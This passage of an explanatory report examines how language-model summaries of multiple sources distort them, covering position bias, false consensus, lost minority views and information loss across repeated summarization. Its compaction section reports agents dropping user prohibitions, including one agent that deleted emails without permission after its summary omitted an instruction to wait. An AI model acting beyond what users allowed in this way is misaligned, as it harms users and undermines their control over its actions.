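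Most tests of long inputs use questions, including Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's test with Balzac's novels. Scoring a summary also differs from scoring an answer, which is either right or wrong. A summary has to divide a limited number of words among all its sources, so a neglected report may get a vague half-sentence instead of disappearing. A leader who reads a briefing can't make up for this neglect by asking better questions, because someone who hasn't heard about the crack in the dam won't ask about it.

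### Order effects in summaries

Ma (2025) measured summaries directly in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, using 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. Each set contained one article that supported abortion rights, one that opposed them and one that was neutral, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to represent all sides fairly, summarized each set in all six possible orders.

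Each article was closer in meaning to the summary, as measured by BERTScore, when it came first than when it came second or third. The difference was 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and position explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in scores. Scores for the second and third positions didn't differ. Position had no significant effect on word overlap or on the results of an entailment check, so a model can evidently lean towards the first article without copying its phrases or making more errors. It is unclear how much a reader would notice. BERTScore can miss important changes, such as a lost hedge, so a small difference in score could hide a real shift in emphasis or reflect nothing important.

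The largest recent test used video instead of text. For *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) gave nine models two or four short clips at once and asked for a summary of each. They rotated the clips so that each one appeared in every position, and measured coverage, the share of a human-written description that the model's summary included. For four clips, they compared the middle with the edges:

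middle-edge gap = (C₂ + C₃) ÷ 2 − (C₁ + C₄) ÷ 2

where C₁ to C₄ are the coverage scores by position. A negative result means that the model neglected the middle clips.

The results varied by model and by subject. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, had a negative gap in all six sets of clips, the largest being −4.5 points. GPT-5.4 ranged from −2.0 to +1.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from −0.7 to +1.1. With two clips of household activities, GPT-5.4 covered the second about a quarter less well than the first, while Gemini 3.1 Pro covered the second better. Both differences shrank when there were four clips. Each set contained only 27 groups of clips, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The best models had no consistent weakness in the middle, but these inputs were very short compared with a stack of reports.

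The researchers looked at what GPT-5.4 had left out of its weaker summaries and found that these summaries were vaguer. One mentioned a pit stop and loose tyres but not that the crew was changing the tyres. Such omissions would be hard to notice in a briefing, because every source would appear to be represented.

Position can affect accuracy as well as coverage. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) asked whether summaries were less faithful to documents in the middle of the input. They scored each summary sentence against every document and kept the highest score, because comparing the whole summary with each document would understate its faithfulness. A five-sentence summary in which each sentence faithfully reports a different document would appear only 20% faithful to each.

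On four of six collections, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to those at the beginning or end. In one of the exceptions, the prompt asked the model to combine information across documents, and the researchers think this instruction helped the models attend to different parts of the input. They also rearranged the documents so that the most important, judged by similarity to a human summary, came first, in the middle or last. The table gives faithfulness scores out of 100 for GPT-4o's summaries.

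| Collection | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related research papers | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| News articles on one event | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Sections of a scientific paper | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Sections of a medical paper | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Sets of 100 documents | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

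The middle was the worst place for important material in sets of related papers and news articles, but slightly the best among the sections of a single paper. The effect was largest in the sets of 100 documents, about 88,000 words each, where putting the important documents last instead of first raised the score by 22 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain length, models shift their focus to the end. When the researchers added documents to an input one at a time, faithfulness fell and then rose again on several collections.

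These models are two years old, and an automatic checker supplied all the scores, so the effect sizes may not hold today. The results are still evidence against any fixed rule about where to put the most important report, because the best position differed between five-document and 100-document inputs.

### Changing the order and the instructions

The simplest remedy is to put the most important material where the model will use it. Liu, Lin and colleagues suggested moving the most relevant documents towards the start. For a briefing, this requires someone to know which reports matter before anyone has summarized them, and the results for the sets of 100 documents show that the start can be the wrong place.

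Shuffling avoids that problem but can't fix any individual summary, because some report will still be in a position the model neglects. Over many summaries, it keeps the bias from always working against the same source, such as the agency whose name comes in the middle of the alphabet. Wan and colleagues tried to cancel the bias by having a model summarize the documents in every possible order (120 orders for five documents) and then combine the results. The combined summaries were less faithful than those from one plain request, and so were summaries from their other elaborate methods, which split the input and merged partial summaries.

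Comparing summaries made from the same documents in different orders, without merging them, may be more useful. A person could then check any item that appears in only one summary. With 20 reports, the second run could start with the eleventh and end with the tenth, so that the middle reports move to the edges. Reversing the order would only move the tenth report to eleventh place. Nobody has tested how many omissions this comparison would catch, and some differences between runs would be random.

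Telling a model where to focus has a weak effect. Wan and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the top, middle or bottom documents. Faithfulness to the top or bottom documents often rose, but the model often failed to follow the instruction to focus on the middle. Xu, Wu and Chang told two small models to give every video equal attention and found no reliable improvement. For one of the models, coverage became more even partly because it fell at the edges. Asking for longer summaries didn't help either. In one set of clips, coverage of the middle trailed the edges by 2.3 points with two sentences per video and by 4.2 points with six, because the extra space went mostly to the edges.

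Giving InternVL3.5-14B all four videos but asking it to summarize only one per request helped more. Coverage at the model's weakest position rose by 2.9 points on average, although the summaries also became longer. With only two videos, coverage at the weakest position fell by 4.1 points, so the method seems to help only when there are enough sources to crowd each other out.

Repeating the task has had mixed results. When Liu, Lin and colleagues put the question both before and after the input, every model became nearly perfect at finding random codes, but the effect of position hardly changed for real passages. Ma, Wang and colleagues found that repeating the question widened the gap between Vicuna-7B's performance on information in the middle of the input and at the ends. For summaries, placement may matter more than repetition. Xu, Wu and Chang confirmed 52 sentences that described the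 wrong video when the instruction came before the videos, and 96 when it came after them. In a briefing, the same error would credit one agency with another's findings.

### Reasoning first, or training the bias away

Thinking modes look like the strongest remedy when a model answers questions, but they are slower and cost more, and there is little evidence that they help with summaries. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, one of the models in the video test, neglected the middle clips in five of six sets, by 1.2 to 2.8 points. It is a small model, and a large thinking model might well do better with text. Until someone measures that, an office shouldn't assume that a model barely affected by position when answering questions will be as reliable when summarizing.

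Training offers a more lasting repair. An early attempt, *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024), trained a 7-billion-parameter model on synthetic questions whose answers lay in passages of about 128 tokens, placed anywhere in an input of up to 32,000 tokens. Ma, Wang and colleagues derive their method, Exchangeable Self-Distillation, from their formula. It puts the answer document in a random position among 19 shuffled distractors and trains the model to give the answer it gave when it saw that document alone. Training Vicuna-7B this way took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on one graphics processor.

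The team set aside 735 questions and used them only once, at the end. The table shows Vicuna-7B's accuracy on them by the position of the answer among 20 documents, before and after training. The gap is the accuracy at the best position minus the accuracy at the worst.

| Prompt | Version | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Before | 58.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 11.3 |
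| Standard | After | 55.1 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 65.7 | 60.7 | 10.6 |
| Short answer | Before | 54.0 | 46.0 | 41.8 | 44.5 | 54.7 | 48.2 | 12.9 |
| Short answer | After | 53.1 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 62.7 | 59.5 | 58.3 | 9.6 |

The dip in the middle disappeared and average accuracy rose by 9 or 10 points. But with the standard prompt, the gap between positions hardly shrank, because the U-shaped accuracy curve became one that rose toward the end. Results were better in other tests on six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy and accuracy at the worst position rose in all 12 comparisons, and the spread across positions narrowed significantly in nine.

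The method doesn't transfer directly to summaries because it relies on knowing which single document holds the answer, and a summary has no such document. On a set of long-document tasks that included summarizing, the trained Vicuna-7B scored within 1.7 points of the original in every category, so the training did little harm, but there was no sign that it improved summaries. Nobody has yet tested whether the method makes a model draw more evenly on its sources.

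Position bias can also distort checks of a summary against its sources. Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether sources supported a summary, and on the news collection, reordering the same articles changed its accuracy by up to 7.8 points. They recommend comparing each summary sentence with one source at a time and keeping the highest score, so that the order of the sources can't affect the result. This was almost as accurate as giving the judge every source at once (63.3% against 64.1%, where guessing would give 50%), but both methods still make many errors.

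## Disagreement between sources turned into agreement

Suppose five reports describe the same 40 wells. The provincial health office tested the water in a laboratory and reports that 12 wells may be unsafe. The water company inspected the wells by eye and reports 2. Three news sites also report 2, citing the company. A model that summarizes the five reports might write that 2 of the 40 wells may be unsafe. Four reports support that sentence, so it would pass the check that Wan and colleagues recommend, which compares each sentence with its best-matching source. But a leader who read it would not learn that the only laboratory tests gave a number six times as high.

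This error is called false consensus. The summary presents sources that conflict as if they agreed.

### What several sources add to the task

A single document's author has already decided how its parts fit together, but a model summarizing several documents has to work this out itself. It has to recognize which statements answer the same question, since a figure from Monday and one from Thursday may differ without conflicting. It also has to identify real conflicts, decide how much weight to give each source, attribute each claim to whoever made it, and notice when several reports rely on the same original source.

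Ordinary training doesn't directly teach models to weigh conflicting sources. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues point out in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) that developers usually join the sources into one long text and reward the model for predicting the words of a reference summary. This procedure doesn't check whether the summary's finding matches the balance of evidence across the sources.

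One of their examples shows how much judgement the task can require. Two small trials of ibuprofen for children with migraine reported that it worked. Cochrane, a non-profit that reviews medical evidence, produced the human-written summary. Its reviewers rated the evidence as low quality, said that ibuprofen "appears to" help, and warned that there was little information on side effects. They had to judge the quality themselves, because trial authors rarely call their own evidence weak.

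### How a conflict disappears

When sources disagree, a model can take one side. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, gave a model conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles about Vlad the Impaler's night raid on an Ottoman army's camp in 1462. One account treats the raid as a victory and the other as a failed assassination. When asked only to summarize, the model often adopted one version, and a second model rated the summaries 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. The score rose to 0.97 when the prompt asked for the style of a peer-reviewed historian, and to 1.00 when it told the model to preserve the conflict and attribute each claim.

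The test covers one event, and the perfect score is partly circular, because the judge looked for the attribution that the prompt required. The historian's prompt gives better evidence, because it didn't mention a conflict and the model still reported one. The model could evidently detect the disagreement but left it out when asked for an ordinary summary.

Models can also blend conflicting numbers. Creanga and colleagues give the example of 15,000 casualties in one source and 1,500 in another. Neither source supports the average, 8,250. Averaging the five reports on the wells gives 4, which is equally unsupported. A range of "2 to 12 wells" keeps both figures but omits their sources, so it reads like the margin of error of a single survey. The reader can't tell that one figure came from a laboratory and the other from a visual inspection.

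A summary can leave out a finding that only one or two sources report without contradicting any source. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) built a test called DiverseSumm from 245 news stories, with ten articles on each. For every story, they collected questions that the articles answered differently, and human annotators checked the answers. People judged whether each summary sentence was faithful to the articles and how many of the different answers the summary covered. They rated 95.6% of GPT-4's sentences faithful, but its summaries covered only 36.6% of the answers. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 98.4% and 35.7%.

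GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because its context window at the time was too small for all ten articles, so it received only five sentences from each. But GPT-3.5-Turbo received the full articles and did no better. Models with long context windows were best at covering answers that many articles shared. Models working from extracts were better at covering rare answers, possibly because five sentences per article gave every source the same share of the input.

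Liu and colleagues compared human writers with the models of spring 2026 on five collections, one of which was DiverseSumm. They rated the summaries' overall quality but didn't count how many of the conflicting answers the summaries included, so it is unclear whether the 37% has improved. They also found that models follow the order of their sources more closely than people do. This makes conflicts harder to see, because two incompatible figures may end up several paragraphs apart.

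A model can mistake repetition for confirmation. Creanga and colleagues found a human version of this problem in Wikipedia's articles on the Battle of Posada, fought between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330. The Romanian, Hungarian and English editions contained 119 citations in total, but only 2 sources appeared in more than one edition. In the Romanian article, 91% of the citations supported the Romanian view, which created what the researchers call an "illusion of consensus". Even a faithful summary of that article would give readers the same false impression of agreement.

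Counting sources can't correct for this unless someone traces where each one got its information. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026), a system for checking claims, takes a useful first step. It checks each claim separately against PubMed, Google and Wikipedia and reports the model's confidence for each, so a reader can see when one of them disagrees. Confidence was highest when all three agreed. But a Google search can return Wikipedia pages or articles that drew on them, so three matching verdicts may come from a single source. DiverseSumm has a similar limitation, since it groups articles by their answers and doesn't record which outlets copied from the same news agency.

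### Tracking the balance of evidence

Noticing a conflict is only half the task when the reader needs to know which way the evidence leans. DeYoung and colleagues treat a good summary as a weighted average of its sources:

z = (α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₙzₙ) ÷ n

Here zⱼ is what source j found, αⱼ is the weight it should get, and n is the number of sources. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials. In a common kind, each trial's weight is one divided by the variance of its result, so more precise trials count for more. The weighted total is then divided by the sum of the weights.

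Suppose a large trial finds that a drug lowers pain by 10 points, with a variance of 1, and two small trials find no effect, each with a variance of 8. Counting trials gives two to one against the drug, and a plain average gives a reduction of 3.3 points. Weighting each trial by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 1, 0.125 and 0.125, so the weighted average is 10 ÷ 1.25, or 8 points. A summary that treats the three trials as equals gives the small ones too much weight. The same formula can correct for repetition if four reports about the wells that share one origin each get a quarter of their usual weight.

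The team tested whether models' summaries reflect the balance of their sources in two collections. One contained film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where a staff member writes a short consensus for each film. The other contained about 2,600 Cochrane reviews covering 16,500 clinical trials. GPT-4 did well on films at first. The sentiment of its summaries correlated at 0.90 with the share of positive reviews, compared with 0.84 for the human-written summaries.

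The researchers then took films with mixed reviews and deleted between 10% and 100% of the positive reviews, then did the same with the negative ones. The sentiment of a good summary should change accordingly, but the models' summaries changed only when the input changed a lot, and GPT-4's correlation fell to 0.68. Reordering the reviews, which shouldn't matter, also changed the sentiment of the summaries.

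For the medical reviews, a program judged whether each summary reported a significant effect. GPT-4's summaries agreed with the meta-analysis 64% of the time and the human-written ones 69%. The team then took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed enough trials from each to reverse the overall finding. GPT-4's agreement fell to 53%, close to chance. The program is crude, as the 69% for human experts shows, and the 139 reviews may have been harder than the rest, but the drop is still worrying. The researchers suggest that models may have memorized the published conclusions, which would make them look better at weighing evidence than they are. If so, they would lack that help when summarizing reports on a new crisis, which have no published conclusion.

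To correct this, they generated several varied summaries, estimated from the sources what the overall finding should be, and picked the summary that matched it best. If none matched, the system gave no summary. With LED, an older model built for long texts, agreement on the medical reviews rose from 63% to 70%, but the system produced no summary in 36% of cases. GPT-4 barely improved on films because it already did well there. The method also estimated the medical finding by majority vote among the trials, which would give the wrong answer in the pain example.

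### Who gets into a summary of a debate

Parliamentary debates are a good test of attribution because voters need to know which speaker wanted what. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two smaller open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

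The researchers use a toy debate to show that standard scores miss attribution errors. In it, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks this is a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The researchers scored four summaries of the debate with BERTScore, first comparing each whole summary with the whole debate and then comparing them speaker by speaker.

| Summary | Whole debate | Speaker by speaker |
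|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The ordinary method ranks an accurate paraphrase below a summary that reverses two people's positions. For the speaker-by-speaker score, a separate model, Qwen3, reads only the summary and reconstructs what each speaker contributed. BERTScore then compares each reconstruction with the original speech. If the summary omits a speaker or credits the speech to someone else, the reconstruction fails. Three annotators checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. A paraphrase still scores only slightly higher than a serious error (0.56 against 0.51), so the scores are better for comparing groups of speakers than for judging one summary.

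When the models summarized a whole debate in one pass, most of them represented speakers in the middle less well, and the two small models left many of those speakers out. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention didn't change this.

The Claude models represented speakers of other languages less accurately than English speakers, even when working from the Parliament's official English translations. The researchers suspect that some content was already lost in translation, because the Parliament often translated through an intermediate language. Part of the gap could come from the measurement, which compares an English reconstruction with a speech in, for example, Estonian or Maltese. The researchers acknowledge that their data and scoring model are weak for such languages.

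The Claude models' summaries also represented left-of-centre party groups better. The researchers measured recall and precision separately for each group and found that most of the advantage was in recall. The summaries left out more of what right-wing speakers had said, but didn't attribute to them things they hadn't said.

The researchers then split the task into steps. A model first filled in a form for each speech, recording the issue, position, argument, proposal and a few quotations. In the fuller version, it then summarized all the issues together, all the positions together, and so on, before writing the final text. This reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models, but it did not raise every speaker's score. The published coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4 imply that the predicted score rose from about 0.17 to 0.26 for a speaker in the middle and fell from about 0.46 to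 0.38 for the first speaker.

The differences between languages and parties remained. For Phi-4, the party gap became measurable only once the model's summaries covered the middle of the debate. An office that fixes one cause of unequal coverage should therefore check again for others.

### Minority opinions

When a model summarizes comments from the public, who are usually unnamed, an unusual opinion can disappear among hundreds of common ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on written opinions from Americans. For two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked the writers whether they thought most people disagreed with them. A small model trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

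The summaries were less representative of people who said they held minority views, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. A program also picked out opinions with unusual content, such as one that welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race. These scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on representation than the rest. For opinions picked at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the groups doesn't explain the lower scores. The self-described and program-identified minorities overlapped by less than 10%, because people often misjudge how unusual their views are.

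These gaps look small, but the best and worst of the 18 models differed by less than 0.1 overall. The score correlates only moderately with human judgements (about 0.48), though the best general-purpose LLM judge reached only about 0.20. The gaps also don't prove that the summaries were unfair. A short text that gives each view space in proportion to its support will represent rare views less fully, and how much less is acceptable is a matter of judgement.

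### Merging positions before any text is written

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, argue that models handle disagreement badly because they have to settle it while writing, so their system settles it before the summary is written. They use the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, where critics openly disagree about at least one aspect of about 40% of films. For each review, a model records whether the critic liked each of seven aspects, such as the plot, the script and the pacing. An algorithm merges these records into one, and a language model then turns the result into sentences.

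The merging uses a distance. If Kᵢ is the set of opinions in review i, and ω is a candidate overall verdict on every aspect, then d(ω, Kᵢ) measures how far the verdict disagrees with that review. The total distance is

D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

and the algorithm chooses the ω with the smallest total. If several are tied, it averages them. The function f determines how the separate distances combine, and it can change the result completely.

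Suppose three reports state that the wells are safe and the road is open, while a fourth states that the wells are unsafe and the road is closed. If the summary picks the verdict with the fewest total differences from the reports, it picks "safe and open", and the fourth report has no influence. If it instead picks the verdict that keeps the largest difference from any single report as small as possible, "safe and open" loses because it contradicts the fourth report on both questions. "Safe and closed" and "unsafe and open" tie, since each differs from every report on only one question. Their average is halfway on both questions, so the fourth report counts as much as the other three together.

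When every answer is yes or no and any combination of answers is allowed, merging sources by minimizing the total distance to them gives the same result as a majority vote on each question. Aghaebe and colleagues nevertheless present merging as an alternative to majority voting. In this case, a minority view is kept only if the merged record also stores how the sources split.

They compared their system with Fusion-of-N, which asks the model to combine all the reviews as it writes. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10. The table shows the scores for making disagreements explicit and for groundedness, which is how well the reviews supported the summaries' claims.

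| Model | Disagreement, fused while writing | Disagreement, merged first | Groundedness, fused while writing | Groundedness, merged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (3B) | 1.18 | 6.42 | 2.16 | 7.94 |
| LLaMA (8B) | 3.25 | 6.79 | 4.96 | 8.31 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 6.68 | 6.63 | 8.19 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 6.36 | 6.71 | 8.73 | 8.20 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 8.11 | 8.52 |

Merging first greatly helped the two LLaMA models, whose fused summaries were often incomplete. It made little difference to the Qwen models and made GPT-5 clearly worse at showing disagreement. The method therefore makes weak models more reliable, but these results give no reason to expect it to help a leading model. The researchers read summaries for 50 films themselves and broadly agreed with the scores, but they chose those films because the outputs differed, and they knew what they were looking for.

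The list of aspects is also limiting. It works for films, which critics judge in similar terms, but if "dams" weren't on the list, a summary would omit a crack in a dam that only one report mentions. A less drastic approach is to choose what to include before writing, without reducing it to yes or no. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) does this with DiverseSumm, by selecting key points from the articles and having a model rewrite only those as a summary.

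### Fringe views and fair representation

A model that always reports both sides can mislead as badly as one that reports only the majority. If 19 field teams measure clean water and an anonymous post claims that the wells are poisoned, a summary that gives each claim one sentence would suggest that the question is open. Creanga and colleagues recognize this risk and separate disputes of interpretation, such as whether a war was justified, from disputes of fact, such as the number of casualties. In a dispute of fact, the disagreement is worth reporting, but the claims may not be equally credible.

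Neutrality can also mean removing the sources' slant. *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (Lei and Huang, 2025) used sets of three news articles about one event, from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. Its system first maps which events all three outlets report and which appear in only one. Giving GPT-4 this map lowered an automatic score for political polarization from 75.9 to 31.8. Showing GPT-3.5 a single example lowered its score from 77.3 to 44.3, so much of the gain may be possible without the map. A lower score means that the text sounds less partisan, but it doesn't show whether a reader could still tell what the outlets disagreed about.

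No single rule for dividing a summary's space among differing views suits every document. Cunningham and colleagues require equal accuracy for every speaker, which makes sense in a parliament, where members have equal standing. For a public consultation, space in proportion to support seems fairer, as long as the summary states how many people held each view. Neither rule works for evidence, because one careful measurement can outweigh ten guesses, and repeated copies of the same guess should count only once.

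A briefing for a decision should also include a dissenting report, even if few sources share it, when it comes from someone in a position to know or when acting on the majority view would be disastrous if the dissenter is right. The briefing should make clear who disagrees and on what evidence, so that it doesn't seem to endorse the claim. For the wells, it could read, "Laboratory tests by the health office suggest that 12 of 40 wells may be unsafe. The water company, which inspected the wells by eye, reports 2 unsafe wells, and three news sites repeat its figure."

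Cunningham and colleagues' measure suggests a simple way to check a draft. Someone who hasn't seen the sources reads the summary and writes down what each source claims, what the claim is based on, and which other sources it disagrees with. A colleague then compares these notes with the originals. The colleague should also look up where each report got its information, because a summary can describe five reports accurately without showing that four of them rely on the same source.

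## Summaries made from other summaries

An office that has to condense 300 situation reports rarely does it in one step. A model may first summarize each report in a paragraph, then merge each district's paragraphs into a page, then merge the district pages, and finally cut the result to half a page for a minister. The distortions described so far can occur at each step.

### Where information drops out

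The table follows a long report on water safety through the four steps and shows where each kind of loss is most likely.

| Step | What happens | What can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk | A program cuts the text into pieces that fit the model | Links between distant passages. A note on page 3 that the test kit misses low levels of contamination lands in a different piece from the results on page 60. |
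| Summarize | A model condenses each piece without seeing the others | Weak signals that matter only together. Three cases of diarrhoea at one clinic look trivial, and so do three at each of nine other clinics. |
| Merge | A model combines the partial summaries | Who reported what and when, and whether they disagreed, which produces false consensus. |
| Shorten | A model cuts the merged text to length | Qualifiers such as "may", "in one district" or "as of Tuesday", because the sentence still reads well without them. |

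A merge can repair a link that chunking cut, but only if both partial summaries kept their half of it. Otherwise the loss is permanent. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI models, explains why with a standard result called the data processing inequality. If X is the original text, Z is a compressed version of it, and A is the answer to some later question, then

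I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A later model can fill a gap with something plausible, but it is guessing.

*ConCise* (2026), a method for research systems that search in several rounds, applies the inequality to chains. After the round that introduces a fact, a running summary can lose information about it but not gain any, unless a later source repeats the fact and gives it another chance to be included. Situation reports tend to repeat their main findings but state a caveat only once, so the findings probably survive better than the caveats.

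Many search tools index documents by short summaries, and Liu and colleagues note that the quality of those summaries limits what the search can find. An office that summarizes its search results may already be adding a second layer of summary without realizing it.

### If 80% of caveats survive each layer

Suppose that each layer keeps 80% of the caveats it receives. Of 100 caveats in the originals, 80 survive the first layer, 64 the second and 51 the third:

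0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

After five layers, 33 are left. For 95 of the 100 to survive three layers, each layer would have to keep 98.3% of them.

The calculation assumes that later layers lose caveats at the same rate as the first, but the later rate may be lower or higher. It may be lower because some caveats are easier to lose than others. If half of them always survive and the other half survive each layer 60% of the time, the first layer keeps 80% of the caveats, and 61% survive all three layers. The later rate may be higher because a first summary can save space by cutting padding and repetition, while a third has mostly substance left to cut.

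Some distortions happen almost entirely in the first pass, like the changes to scientific findings in Belem and colleagues' repeated paraphrases. Others keep accumulating with each pass, like the changes to X-ray sentences. An office therefore can't estimate the distortion from three layers of summary by measuring it in one layer and multiplying by three.

*MaxIM* (2026), a method for training models to update a running summary, gives an upper limit on information loss, not an estimate of it. Under its assumptions, if each update loses at most ε of the needed information, then t updates lose at most t × ε. The limit grows with every update, so it guarantees little about a summary revised 50 times.

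### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested how text changes when models repeatedly process it without being asked to shorten it. Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral (7B) translated 450 short English passages into another language and back 100 times, starting each round from the previous round's English. The passages came from book summaries, film scripts and news articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet split the results into individual claims and checked them against the original.

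In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation into Thai and back, the story was about a bus that was fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for colliding with a rock.

Chains through Thai lost facts roughly 2.5 to 5.5 times as fast as chains through French, depending on the model and the type of text. Chains that mixed several languages and models scored 0.05 to 0.08 out of 1 by the tenth round and 0.04 by the hundredth, so nearly all the loss came early. When the models only rephrased English news articles, with an instruction to preserve the full meaning, the loss was steadier and hadn't clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

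Prompts that explicitly banned additions and omissions preserved more facts. Lowering the temperature also helped. At a temperature close to 0, a chain through French lost a little in the first two rounds and then stabilized, whereas at temperature 1 it kept getting worse. This is probably because a nearly deterministic model settles on wording that it then reproduces each time. The stable wording can still be inaccurate, because the chain also preserves any error from the first rounds.

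The experiment shows that errors can build up even without compression. But it used small models, and translation differs from summarizing, so its rates don't transfer to a briefing with three or four layers.

### What compaction loses

Better evidence on current models comes from AI agents, systems in which a model works through a long task using tools such as a file editor. When the record of an agent's work nears the limit of the context window, a model summarizes the record, the system discards it, and the agent continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can happen dozens of times in a long task.

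Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated, and an LLM judge checked whether the next summary kept them. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints according to this judge and 75.5% according to a second. They dropped 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what to do or touch.

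The researchers suspect that a model writing such a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task and drops prohibitions because it can continue without them. An agent can also recover a specification from its half-finished files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

They measured repeated losses on a task that required agents to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. The summary prompt instructed models to include constraints that should persist, but the models differed greatly in how many they kept.

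| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rules missing, of three | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.73 |
| Summaries missing at least one rule | 43% | 90% | 99% |
| Summaries missing all three rules | 0% | 25% | 80% |

Across the models, an average of 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The judge's results closely matched a human check of 110 summaries, though the judge was slightly too lenient.

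The first summary kept about 69% of the rules. Ten rounds at that rate would leave under 3%, but about 36% remained, so rules that survived once were evidently more likely to survive again. Some of the rise also reflects the mix of models, because the GPT models needed more compactions than Claude Opus 4.6 and so probably wrote most of the late summaries.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, found that later rounds of summarizing lost a larger share of the remaining details than the first round did. They placed 20 unusual project decisions in a long conversation, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of the usual 3, and summarized it repeatedly with more work in between. After one round, 91% of the decisions survived, after two 62%, and after three 46%. If each round had lost decisions at the first round's rate, 75% would have survived all three. The text was 9 times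 shorter after the first round and 31 times shorter after the third, so the later rounds had less padding to remove.

A model that had lost the record of a decision confidently used the usual default instead. Similarly, a reader of a briefing might assume that a figure covers the whole province because nothing in the text limits it to one district.

Checking the finished work may not reveal such losses. Salle and colleagues found that task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely depended on how early compaction began, even though their summaries were dropping rules.

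### Why retention ranges from 0% to 98%

Losses were much heavier in other tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied side constraints, which are instructions that limit how a system does a task without changing the task's goal. In one test, a user asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

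The researchers then inserted 15 side constraints into long records of chats, tool use and online research. On average, 17% remained after a single compaction. Using the same prompt for both, which included a heading for constraints and preferences, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints in the research records and 6.7% in the chats. Given a general request for a summary instead, it kept 26% in the research records and 28.3% in the chats.

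Several features of the input mattered:

- **Length:** Retention reached about 90% in tool-use records of 10,000 tokens and fell as the records grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed at roughly the same length, so longer records left less room for each item.
- **Position:** Constraints near the end, next to the request for a summary, usually survived best. One setup kept 36% of those at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end.
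- **Wording and repetition:** Calling a constraint important helped, and so did repeating it, though the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

The gap between 17% and 81% probably comes from differences in both the models and the material. Wang and colleagues mostly tested small or open models and placed one instruction among mostly unrelated text, while Salle and colleagues used real sessions from a commercial coding agent. Artificial placement can't be the whole explanation, because no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software projects. Neither average reliably predicts how another system will perform.

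### Fact recall at different compression ratios

Zahn and Chana also tested whether models could recall exact facts from summaries. They used 2,000 invented drug measurements and varied how much a model had to compress them. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

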